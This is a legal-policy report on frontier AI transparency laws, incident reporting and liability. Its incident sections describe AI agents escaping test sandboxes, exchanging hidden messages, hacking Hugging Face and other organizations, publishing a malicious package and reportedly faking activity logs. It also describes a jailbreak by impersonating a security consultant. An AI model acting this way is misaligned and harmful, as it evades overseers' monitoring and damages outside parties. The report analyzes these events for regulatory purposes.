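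The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or disclosures of uncontroversial facts about commercial products. A state defending an AI law would quote that passage, but it does not specify how much disagreement makes a fact controversial. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) identifies two further uncertainties. Courts disagree about how far commercial speech extends beyond advertising, and some judges, still a minority, would confine *Zauderer* to laws that prevent deception, the only setting in which the Supreme Court has applied it.

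### Facts and opinions in the Ninth Circuit

The Ninth Circuit covers California, so its decisions matter most for SB 53. In 2019 it upheld a Berkeley rule requiring phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The court applied *Zauderer*, even though scientists disagreed about whether such radiation was dangerous, because the warning described the guidelines accurately and did not make the shops take sides in a heated political argument.

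Two California laws failed in court in 2024. One, challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, required social media companies to report on how they moderated hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalization, among other subjects. The court suggested that a state could require a company to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies. But this law also required companies to say whether and how they defined subjects the state had chosen, such as "misinformation", even if they had never defined them. The court held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

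*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that required online businesses to assess the risks their products posed to children and plan how to reduce them. The court objected that businesses had to give opinions on what content might harm a child and then act on those opinions. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, even though the assessments went only to the attorney general, on request.

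Courts can also reject a warning because researchers disagree about the danger. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit did so with cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods. These rulings are hard to reconcile with the decision on phones. The best explanation may be that businesses in Berkeley had to tell customers what a federal guideline was, while businesses giving the cancer warnings had to tell them that a product was dangerous.

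The newest decision is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, from November 9, 2026. California's SB 253 required large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 required reports on the financial risks they faced from climate change. A divided Ninth Circuit panel let the state require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The panel treated these disclosures as commercial speech and compared them to product warnings for investors, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, and the panel did not decide whether to apply the *Zauderer* test, which is easier for the state to meet.

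The panel blocked the duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers, because a company does not control those emissions and often has to estimate them. It also blocked all of SB 261. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law's risk reports required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to make value judgements about how they should respond to climate change. The panel held that the reports were not commercial speech and that requiring them failed strict scrutiny, because California could have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly.

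These are rulings on preliminary injunctions, so the court decided only who was likely to win. A larger panel or the Supreme Court may take up the case. For now, the government can probably require a company in the Ninth Circuit to publish measurements of its own operations, but the company has a strong argument against being forced to publish its opinion on a contested danger.

### X.AI v. Bonta

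The first major test for AI concerns California's AB 2013, a training-data disclosure law in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who offers the state's residents a generative AI system, free or paid. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train the system. The twelve required topics include the sources or owners of the data, its approximate quantity, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or text generated by other models. The law covers systems released since January 2022.

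xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued as the law was taking effect. Its complaint called AB 2013 "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, reports, and argued that the state was taking its property without paying for it. It also argued that the law was too vague to follow and that it compelled speech for a political reason, to root out bias in training data and so influence what models say. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue, and both posted summaries. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the summaries as general, OpenAI's especially. If the state accepts documents like these, xAI will struggle to show that complying would give away anything valuable. Its property claim does get some help from the reach back to 2022, since companies could not have expected the duty when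 they trained those models.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a developer had used certain medical data, which is not a political question. The language about bias that xAI relied on came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from the statute or any legislator.

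Bernal said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought it implausible that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he also thought evidence might later show that they had little value or that the law demanded more than it needed to, and he noted that consumers' curiosity generally does not justify compelling speech. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits," which fell short of the likelihood of success required for a preliminary injunction.

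xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse him. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

*Sanchez*, decided nine days before the argument, should help California, because a training dataset is at least as much part of a company's own operations as its emissions. The required topic closest to a judgement is how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and even that concerns the company's own product. xAI's better argument is that the benefit of a vague summary of training data is mostly assumed, whereas in *Sanchez* the state had studies showing that emissions reports had an effect. If California lost for that reason, it would affect SB 53 little. A ruling that training summaries are not commercial speech would be much more serious, because it would expose almost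 every public report on a model to strict scrutiny.

### SB 53 clause by clause

A court hearing a challenge to SB 53 would have to consider each duty separately. The law has an express severability clause, so the rest of it could survive if a court struck down one duty. That is an advantage over SB 253, whose valid parts could still be struck down if the district court decides they cannot be separated from the part on suppliers and customers.

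The basic facts in a model report are the safest disclosures to require under free-speech law. A release date or a list of supported languages is uncontroversial, concerns the company's own product and helps customers. The requirement is more vulnerable when the developer sells nothing. A nonprofit that publishes a model's weights for free could argue that its report isn't commercial speech because there is no transaction. Bernal's reasoning covers free products, because people still have to choose between them, but it fits a research release less well. New York exempts universities, which would be the most sympathetic challengers, and California could do the same.

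The requirement to publish a safety framework is the next most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. California would cite the suggestion in *X Corp.* that a state may require a company to publish its existing policies. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature said that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. The law also lets each company decide the substance of its framework, including its danger thresholds.

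A developer would answer that SB 53 requires companies to write new policies as well as disclose existing ones. A company that has never written down when a model becomes dangerous must now do so, using the state's definition of catastrophic risk and list of topics. That resembles both the moderation categories in *X Corp.* and the duty to assess and reduce risks in *NetChoice*. California probably has the better argument, because weight security and incident response are engineering matters, and a company can describe how it handles them without endorsing anything. The requirement to set out thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous is more vulnerable to challenge. The legislature could protect it by letting a company state that it has no policy on a topic, which would also be useful information.

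The duty to follow the framework regulates conduct, much as the law on deceptive business practices punishes a company that breaks a public promise. Requiring a company to give reasons for a change compels speech, but courts have applied *Zauderer* to a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares. A company can comply by writing a sentence or two in its own words.

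The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are the disclosures most open to constitutional challenge. A developer would compare them to the climate-risk reports in *Sanchez*. To say whether a model creates a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing more than 50 people, a company has to predict what attackers will do, how well safeguards will hold and what else might go wrong. Experts disagree about all of this, and AI risk has become a political subject. A company that thinks the fears are exaggerated must still discuss its product in the state's terms. If the court applied strict scrutiny, the company would add that California could instead encourage voluntary reports, or test models itself and publish the results.

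California would reply that the law requires a summary of assessments the company has already made under its own framework. The statute does not dictate a conclusion, so the company can report that it found no material risk. The information concerns the company's own product and matters to buyers, since a hospital choosing a model has good reason to ask whether the model might escape control. Preventing mass casualties is also a more immediate interest than informing investors about the climate. The legislature found that not all developers were voluntarily providing consistent and sufficient information, and officials cannot estimate a model's abilities from outside the way they might estimate a factory's emissions.

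The outcome may depend on what the summaries must contain. "The model completed the simulated attack in 7 of 50 runs with its safeguards off" is a measurement, like tons of carbon dioxide, while "The risk of a catastrophic attack is acceptably low" combines a prediction with a value judgement. SB 53 does not separate the two. A legally safer version would require the company to list the tests, who ran them, the scores and whether any result crossed one of the company's own thresholds. Any overall verdict would be optional. Little would be lost, because a company's verdict on its own product is the least informative part of the report. This version follows the advice of Sokhansanj and Arnold, who tell legislators to ask for facts, tie them to the product and avoid imposing the government's framing of contested issues.

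Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Confidentiality makes the duty less intrusive, and a regulator can hardly oversee a model it does not know about. But *NetChoice* shows that a report can face strict scrutiny even if the public never sees it. These summaries may also be harder to classify as commercial speech than public disclosures, because nobody outside the company is buying the model. As with required tests, the state could avoid most of the difficulty by sending its own inspectors or asking for existing test records.

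SB 53's ban on false statements covers any materially misleading statement by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models, not only statements in the required documents or to customers. The ban looks like the easiest clause to defend, since the First Amendment does not protect fraud and SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it could also reach opinions. If a chief executive wrote in a newspaper that fears about the company's next model were nonsense, the attorney general would have to decide whether that opinion was misleading and unreasonable, which is close to policing one side of a public debate. Even deliberate falsehoods have some protection, since the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). The legislature could avoid the problem by limiting the clause to factual claims made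 in required documents or to customers, investors and regulators, and by requiring proof that the company knew the claim was false.

The redaction clause helps the state in court. Sokhansanj calls it a safety valve because a company that can withhold its trade secrets has much less reason to claim that the state took them. But the clause also weakens the published report. In California, nobody routinely compares the published version with the original, so a company could remove embarrassing results and cite cybersecurity as the reason. In Illinois, however, the auditor will be able to see the full text.

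The laws in the other two states, Illinois and New York, carry additional legal risks. Illinois requires a company to publish an auditor's findings on its own website, including any criticism of the company. Requirements to publish audited accounts are a respectable precedent, but the state could avoid the compelled-speech question by posting the report itself. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services can require additional disclosures. It could demand test scores, or it could demand opinions, a requirement that would fail in the Ninth Circuit. New York is in the Second Circuit, where *Sanchez* is not binding.

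### Evidence that disclosure changes conduct

Under *Central Hudson*, a state must show that its disclosure law directly advances its aim, so whether disclosure works is also a legal question. In *Sanchez*, the panel credited studies finding that emissions fell by roughly 7 to 8 percent when companies had to report their own emissions. California had no comparable evidence for making companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, and the panel counted that against it.

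Nobody appears to have measured a similar effect for frontier AI. Measuring it would be hard because SB 53 is less than a year old and covers only a handful of large companies. Most of them had published frameworks before the law required it, so a researcher cannot simply attribute the frameworks' contents to the law. A disclosure law did get OpenAI and Anthropic to publish summaries of their training data, but the summaries don't show that either company changed how it chose that data. SB 53 also did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face about six months after the law took effect, although a single incident is little evidence of how many others a published framework might have averted.

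Disclosure requirements can reasonably be expected to have some effect. A company that has announced a threshold will find it awkward to release a model that crosses it, and SB 53 allows a fine if the company's framework forbade the release. AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But SB 53's fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. The attorney general can enforce a framework that forbids release if the model completes more than a tenth of the attack tests, but not one that promises "appropriate safeguards." The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance, as the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would, so it will not fix this problem.

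The law requires companies to publish material changes to their frameworks, with reasons, so researchers could count how often companies replace a numerical threshold with a general phrase. If this happened often, a legislature might do better to require specific test results in every report. That requirement would also be easier to defend under *Sanchez* than one asking for the company's opinion of the risk.

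## Reporting incidents to the authorities

An incident report informs an authority of something that has gone wrong, so that officials can respond and other companies can check for the same fault, whereas safety frameworks and model reports mostly describe what a developer expects to happen. California's reporting rule faced its first hard test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had broken into other organizations' systems. None of the breaches triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

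### Harm, near misses and dangerous behavior

Suppose an AI agent tries to get out of a sealed test environment. If it escapes and wipes a hospital's records, it has caused harm. If it escapes but an engineer happens to stop it before it reaches the hospital, the incident is a near miss. If it never gets out but deletes the log entries that show its attempt, nobody was close to being hurt, but the developer still has reason to worry because its monitoring may miss the next attempt.

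California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

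Only the deception clause applies when no harm has occurred, and no item on the list covers near misses as such. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, has the same four items. The Illinois definitions closely follow both laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU's AI Act also requires reporting only when there is harm, but the threshold is much lower. A "serious incident" can be serious damage to one person's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights elsewhere.

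In Congress, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would make developers report safety incidents to the Commerce Department and let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The revised bill would also require reports of near misses and of events that a developer should have known about, according to Representative Trahan's November summary.

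### From discovery to warning

| Rule | What developers report | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Closely modeled on the same list | Within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
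| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm, all from learning of the model's involvement | In force for signatories |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Safety incidents and near misses | Covers events the developer knew or should have known about | Proposed |

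The Illinois figure comes from Tech Jacks Solutions, which described the bill before the state House voted on it.

California and New York also require developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But stealing a model's weights doesn't count as a critical safety incident until it leads to an injury, so neither deadline applies when a gang has stolen weights and is about to use them. Legislators could fix this by dropping the injury requirement for stolen weights.

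A California report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. It need not identify the cause, the victims or the remedy. Signatories to the European Code must report the chain of events, the harm, the victims and their own response, and eventually analyze the root cause. They must update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

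California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. It can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public cannot get them through a records request. CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators may receive redacted copies. Starting in January 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature a yearly summary without names. New York's first summary is due a year later.

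The system is weakest at warning others. SB 53 does not require the office to alert other developers or the victims of an attack, and a yearly summary would arrive too late to help either. Some evidence suggests that quick warnings work. Anthropic began searching its own test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its breach, and by the next day had found three breaches of its own.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

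Under SB 53, large developers also send the emergency office confidential quarterly summaries of internal risk, whether or not an incident has occurred. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office, whereas New York's office has to agree to the change.

The summaries could reveal a dangerous research model that the company never plans to release. But the duty covers only assessments the company has made, and SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain. A company could report that its overall risk was low without mentioning that agents had twice reached the internet. SB 53 also restricts the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, and its clause on passing reports to other agencies does not mention the summaries. New York expressly allows its office to share them. A short list of required facts, such as the number of times a model got past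 a security control, would make the summaries much more useful.

### Testing the definitions on the 2026 breaches

OpenAI's agents started leaving each other messages on an internal software server in May, during training, and one agent reached the internet on May 26. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not realize what the messages meant. The company rebuilt the server and resumed its tests, but the agents found a new way out. They were looking for answers to a hacking test, and carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, according to a Politico article quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

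Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. It had already contacted the FBI, according to Lowenstein Sandler. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company connected the two events on July 20 and disclosed its role the next day. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) said its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the same incident.

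Anthropic's cases were less sophisticated and went unnoticed for longer. Its agents were attempting simulated break-ins, but the company and its testing partner had misconfigured the machines and left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest breach to April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic notified the three affected organizations on July 27. The two it reached at first had not noticed anything, so a law that relied on victims to report would have produced no reports.

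None of these events met the harm requirements in SB 53, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Whether OpenAI's case met the deception clause is less clear. The exemption for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring whether its models could hack test software. The first messages also appeared during training. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nevertheless reads the exemption as covering OpenAI's test. According to Mission Local, the evaluation group METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer's monitoring.

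The emergency office told legislators on August 10 that no report was due, 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings. The office may still be right, but the answer is less obvious than its testimony suggested. A report is due only if the agents' deception also showed "materially increased catastrophic risk," and the law does not define how much is material. The state attorney general is investigating the hack.

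Each rule would have produced a different due date:

| Rule | OpenAI (made the link on July 20) | Anthropic (found the breaches on July 24) |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | August 4, if the deception clause applied | No report |
| New York's rule, had it been in force | July 23, on the same condition | No report |
| EU Code of Practice | July 25, if the breach was serious | July 29, if the breaches were serious |
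| FRONTIER Act, revised, had it been law | Reportable, possibly from late May | Reportable, possibly from April |

Both companies had signed the European Code. OpenAI could have argued that the model mainly responsible was a research model not covered by the AI Act, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, had copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. The European Commission could not yet impose fines in July.

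The due dates also depend on who inside the company has to know. If the late-May observations counted as discovery, a California report would have been due by mid-June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Starting the deadline only when senior managers understand an event would give companies with poor internal communication more time to report. New York has a better test, which is whether the developer had learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Trahan's "should have known" standard is stricter still, because a developer could not excuse itself by failing to look. OpenAI had not run its monitors for dangerous reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the standard would need a precise list of reportable events, or developers would have to guess what to look for.

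### What gets people to report

Aviation shows the value of reporting near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding an air traffic controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

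The FAA set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may contact a pilot for details. They then remove the names and send out alerts about hazards. The FAA waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days and meets certain other conditions. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must report accidents separately. The program receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

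NASA's reporting channel for pilots is harder to copy for AI developers because so few companies build frontier models that removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Any engineer would have recognized OpenAI in an anonymous account of the Hugging Face attack. A NASA-style channel would work better for individual staff, such as an engineer who left a test machine connected to the internet and doesn't want to tell a manager.

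Companies often don't report cyberattacks unless the law requires it. When the FBI infiltrated the systems of the Hive ransomware gang in 2022, it found that only about 20 percent of the gang's victims had reported to law enforcement. Under a federal law passed that year, operators of critical infrastructure must report a major cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The details depend on rules from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Its 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organizations and produced an estimated 210,000 reports by 2033.

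Frontier AI would generate far fewer reports of real breaches. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached an outside organization's systems, about one in 23,500. Lesser events, such as an agent probing its test environment for a way out, are probably much more common, and requiring developers to report each one within 72 hours would make the few serious ones hard to find. A sensible compromise would keep the short deadline for breaches and escapes and let developers report lesser events in the quarterly summaries.

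Immunity encourages reporting but can deprive victims of evidence. The 2022 cyber law handles this fairly well. Reports and drafts prepared solely for them cannot be used as evidence in court, and regulators generally cannot base an enforcement case on a report alone. Victims can still demand the company's original logs and emails, which are not protected. SB 53 only exempts reports from public-records requests, which would not stop a victim's lawyer from seeking the company's own copy. Adding the federal protection to SB 53 would remove one reason for companies to write vague reports. In exchange, the law should require companies to notify anyone whose systems their model entered, since people cannot ask for evidence of a breach they don't know about.

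### Whistleblowers

Employees can report when their company doesn't. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

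Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints and give the employee who complained monthly updates on any investigation. Directors and senior officers see the complaints every quarter, except any made against them personally. If the company punishes an employee and the case goes to court, the employee need only show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

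These protections might not have helped someone who saw the agents' messages at OpenAI in May. An engineer who maintained the software server may not have counted as safety staff. If the events were not reportable, OpenAI broke no rule in SB 53 by staying silent, so the engineer would have needed evidence of a catastrophic risk to be protected. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, but only for reporting suspected violations of law, and it is unclear what law a company breaks when its model hacks someone by accident. SB 53 also does not protect employees for reporting to the emergency office, even though that office accepts reports from the public.

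Illinois adds duties for internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there depend on the state's general law. Protecting any worker or contractor who reports an event on a published list, including near misses, would fix most of these problems.

### Compelled reports that the public never sees

A law requiring a confidential, factual report is usually easier to defend under the First Amendment than one requiring a public statement. The company can still tell its customers whatever it likes about the incident, and it doesn't have to repeat the government's message in public. Governments also cannot collect taxes or investigate accidents without requiring people to supply facts. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment firm objected to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission which shares it managed.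 A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the objection, stressing that the commission was the firm's only audience.

The Ninth Circuit gave confidentiality less weight in *NetChoice*, the children's online safety case. The decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Full Value had to list its shares, whereas the businesses in *NetChoice* had to give opinions, which are still opinions when given confidentially.

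The state must also keep the reports secret in practice. California once required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened people's freedom to join and support groups. The state had rarely used the lists in investigations and had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential filings online. A developer's incident report doesn't expose anyone's political associations, so the case is not a close match. But a state that collected incident reports, never analyzed them and leaked them would be in a weak position to defend its reporting requirement.

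Most of what SB 53 requires in an incident report is plainly factual. The exception is the developer's reasons for thinking the incident qualifies, because a company reporting deception must in effect agree that its model showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state could instead ask for the facts and have its own staff classify the event, which would also make the records more consistent. The list of required facts suggested above would also make the internal-use summaries less open to a *NetChoice* challenge.

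Developers might also object that the reports force them to incriminate themselves. Companies cannot use the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination, which belongs only to individuals. An engineer who had to sign a report about their own mistake might have a claim, but in *California v. Byers* (1971) the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring drivers to stop after an accident and give their names. The law applied to all drivers and aimed mainly at settling claims, not at catching criminals. Three years earlier the Court had protected gamblers who refused to register with the tax authorities, because registering amounted to confessing to a crime in most states. A duty on every frontier developer to report accidents is much closer to the driving law, and a state can avoid the problem by putting the duty on the company.

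Trade secrets are a more practical worry, since an incident report may reveal how a company trains or secures its models. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data pesticide makers had submitted to a federal agency, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a trade secret and then reveals it. A company that submits data knowing that officials may disclose it has no such claim. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests and list who else may receive them, so a developer knows the terms before it files. A state that wants to send warnings to other companies should also write that into the law, and limit the warnings to what those companies need to protect themselves.

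## Liability for large-scale harm

An incident report helps officials respond, but a hospital that loses its computers for a week has to sue to recover its losses, usually under tort law, which lets people recover money for harm that others cause them outside a contract. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that the prospect of paying also gives a developer a financial reason to look for dangers before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued to Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate," as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. But courts developed tort law mostly for accidents such as car crashes, and it works less well when a criminal does the damage or when the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

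### A hospital sues for negligence

Suppose someone subscribes to a newly released model, gets past its safeguards by posing as a security consultant, and uses it to break into a hospital group's network. The computers are down for nine days. Two patients die because ambulances have to take them to more distant hospitals, and the group loses $80 million. The attacker lives abroad and has no money, so the hospital group and the two families sue the developer.

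To win a negligence claim, plaintiffs must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

It is uncertain whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to people harmed by criminals using its model, because people generally don't have to protect strangers from criminals, although they must take care when their own conduct creates a risk. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. A developer would cite that case. A plaintiff would answer that a gun maker loses control of a gun when it sells it, while a company running a closed model can monitor each customer and cut off the account. A developer that had published its model's weights would be in a position much closer to the gun maker's.

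Courts often judge negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a better monitoring system costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $100 million attack by ten percentage points, it prevents $10 million of expected harm, and the developer should have bought it. A developer that had ignored its own published safety framework would be in a worse position. But a developer that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing, even though the attack succeeded. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne gives this as a reason to doubt that negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents.

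The next obstacle is that a court may treat the attacker's deliberate crime as a superseding cause unless it was foreseeable. A superseding cause ends the responsibility of anyone whose earlier actions contributed to the harm. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the building's owner sued the makers of the fertilizer in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, partly because it considered the bombers' acts a superseding cause. But in 2003 a federal judge in New York let families of September 11 victims sue Boeing over weak cockpit doors, because the doors were supposed to keep hijackers out. The hospital's case looks more like the Boeing one, since developers build safeguards to stop attackers and publish test results about how well they work. A developer that had measured its model's ability to carry out a cyberattack would struggle to argue that such an attack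 was unforeseeable.

Causation may be harder to prove. The hospital must show that the attack would probably have failed without this model. If an older open-weight model could have found the same flaw, the developer will argue that the attacker would have used that instead. The best evidence is the attacker's conversation with the model, but the developer controls the record and might already have deleted it. A jury can also reduce the hospital's award if the hospital left a known flaw unrepaired for months.

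Many courts also reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied that rule to deny claims by businesses that had lost customers during a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The families of the two patients therefore have a stronger claim than the hospital, even though the hospital lost most of the money. In testimony to senators, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, listed weak deterrence of criminal misuse as the first problem with existing liability law.

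### Defective products and dangerous activities

Product liability focuses on the model rather than the developer's behavior. The hospital would have to show that the model was a product, that it was defective when the developer released it, and that the defect caused the harm. For a design defect, courts in most states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm without costing too much or making the product much less useful.

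Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, gives this inconsistency as a reason to legislate. But judges are becoming more willing to apply product liability law. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's maker to proceed.

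The hospital would probably propose a stricter filter as the alternative design. The developer would reply that a stricter filter also blocks harmless work, as happened with Anthropic's Fable, where the filter that blocked Amazon's jailbreak also blocked harmless programming requests more often. A jury would have to weigh the attacks prevented against the work lost, including work by people who repair hospital networks. A negligence case would raise much the same question, so product liability helps the hospital less than its reputation for strictness suggests.

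A plaintiff harmed by an abnormally dangerous activity doesn't have to prove fault or a defect. Under the usual test, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Blasting is the standard example. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that courts should treat frontier AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

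Weil's best argument that AI is not an activity in common use is that only a handful of companies train frontier models, even though a billion people use AI. Similarly, few people blast rock, although everyone uses roads. The risk element seems harder to satisfy, because a judge would need evidence that careful developers still cause serious physical harm, and most harm so far has been to data and money.

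If the hospital persuaded the court, the attacker's crime might matter less. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storehouse in Alaska to hide their theft, and the state's supreme court held its owners strictly liable for the damage to nearby buildings. Other courts might not extend liability that far. The hospital would also still have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model.

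| Claim | What the hospital must prove about the developer or model | Where the case is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty and was careless | No duty; reasonable care taken; financial losses only |
| Product liability | The model was a product with a defective design | No alternative that preserves the model's usefulness |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Releasing the model was highly dangerous even with care, and uncommon | The court doesn't accept that description |

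Developers can also raise free-speech and immunity defenses, though Lyons thinks these leave room for many claims (*AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, 2026).

### When the agent has no criminal behind it

When a model breaks into a network on its own, no criminal's decision comes between the company and the harm. But the main federal hacking law requires intent, and an engineer who misconfigures a test does not intend a break-in. According to Stanciuc, Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." This seems too strong for negligence, which doesn't require intent, but it describes criminal law fairly well.

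Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Developers can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The section therefore helps people harmed by an AI agent acting outside human control, but does little for a hospital attacked by a person using AI.

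The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 over the Hugging Face attack. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group accuses the company of breaking California's computer crime law and seeks court orders but no damages. Its founder said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. To sue under the state's unfair competition law, the group must show that it was injured itself, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff diverted to explaining the incident. A judge could easily find that insufficient. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

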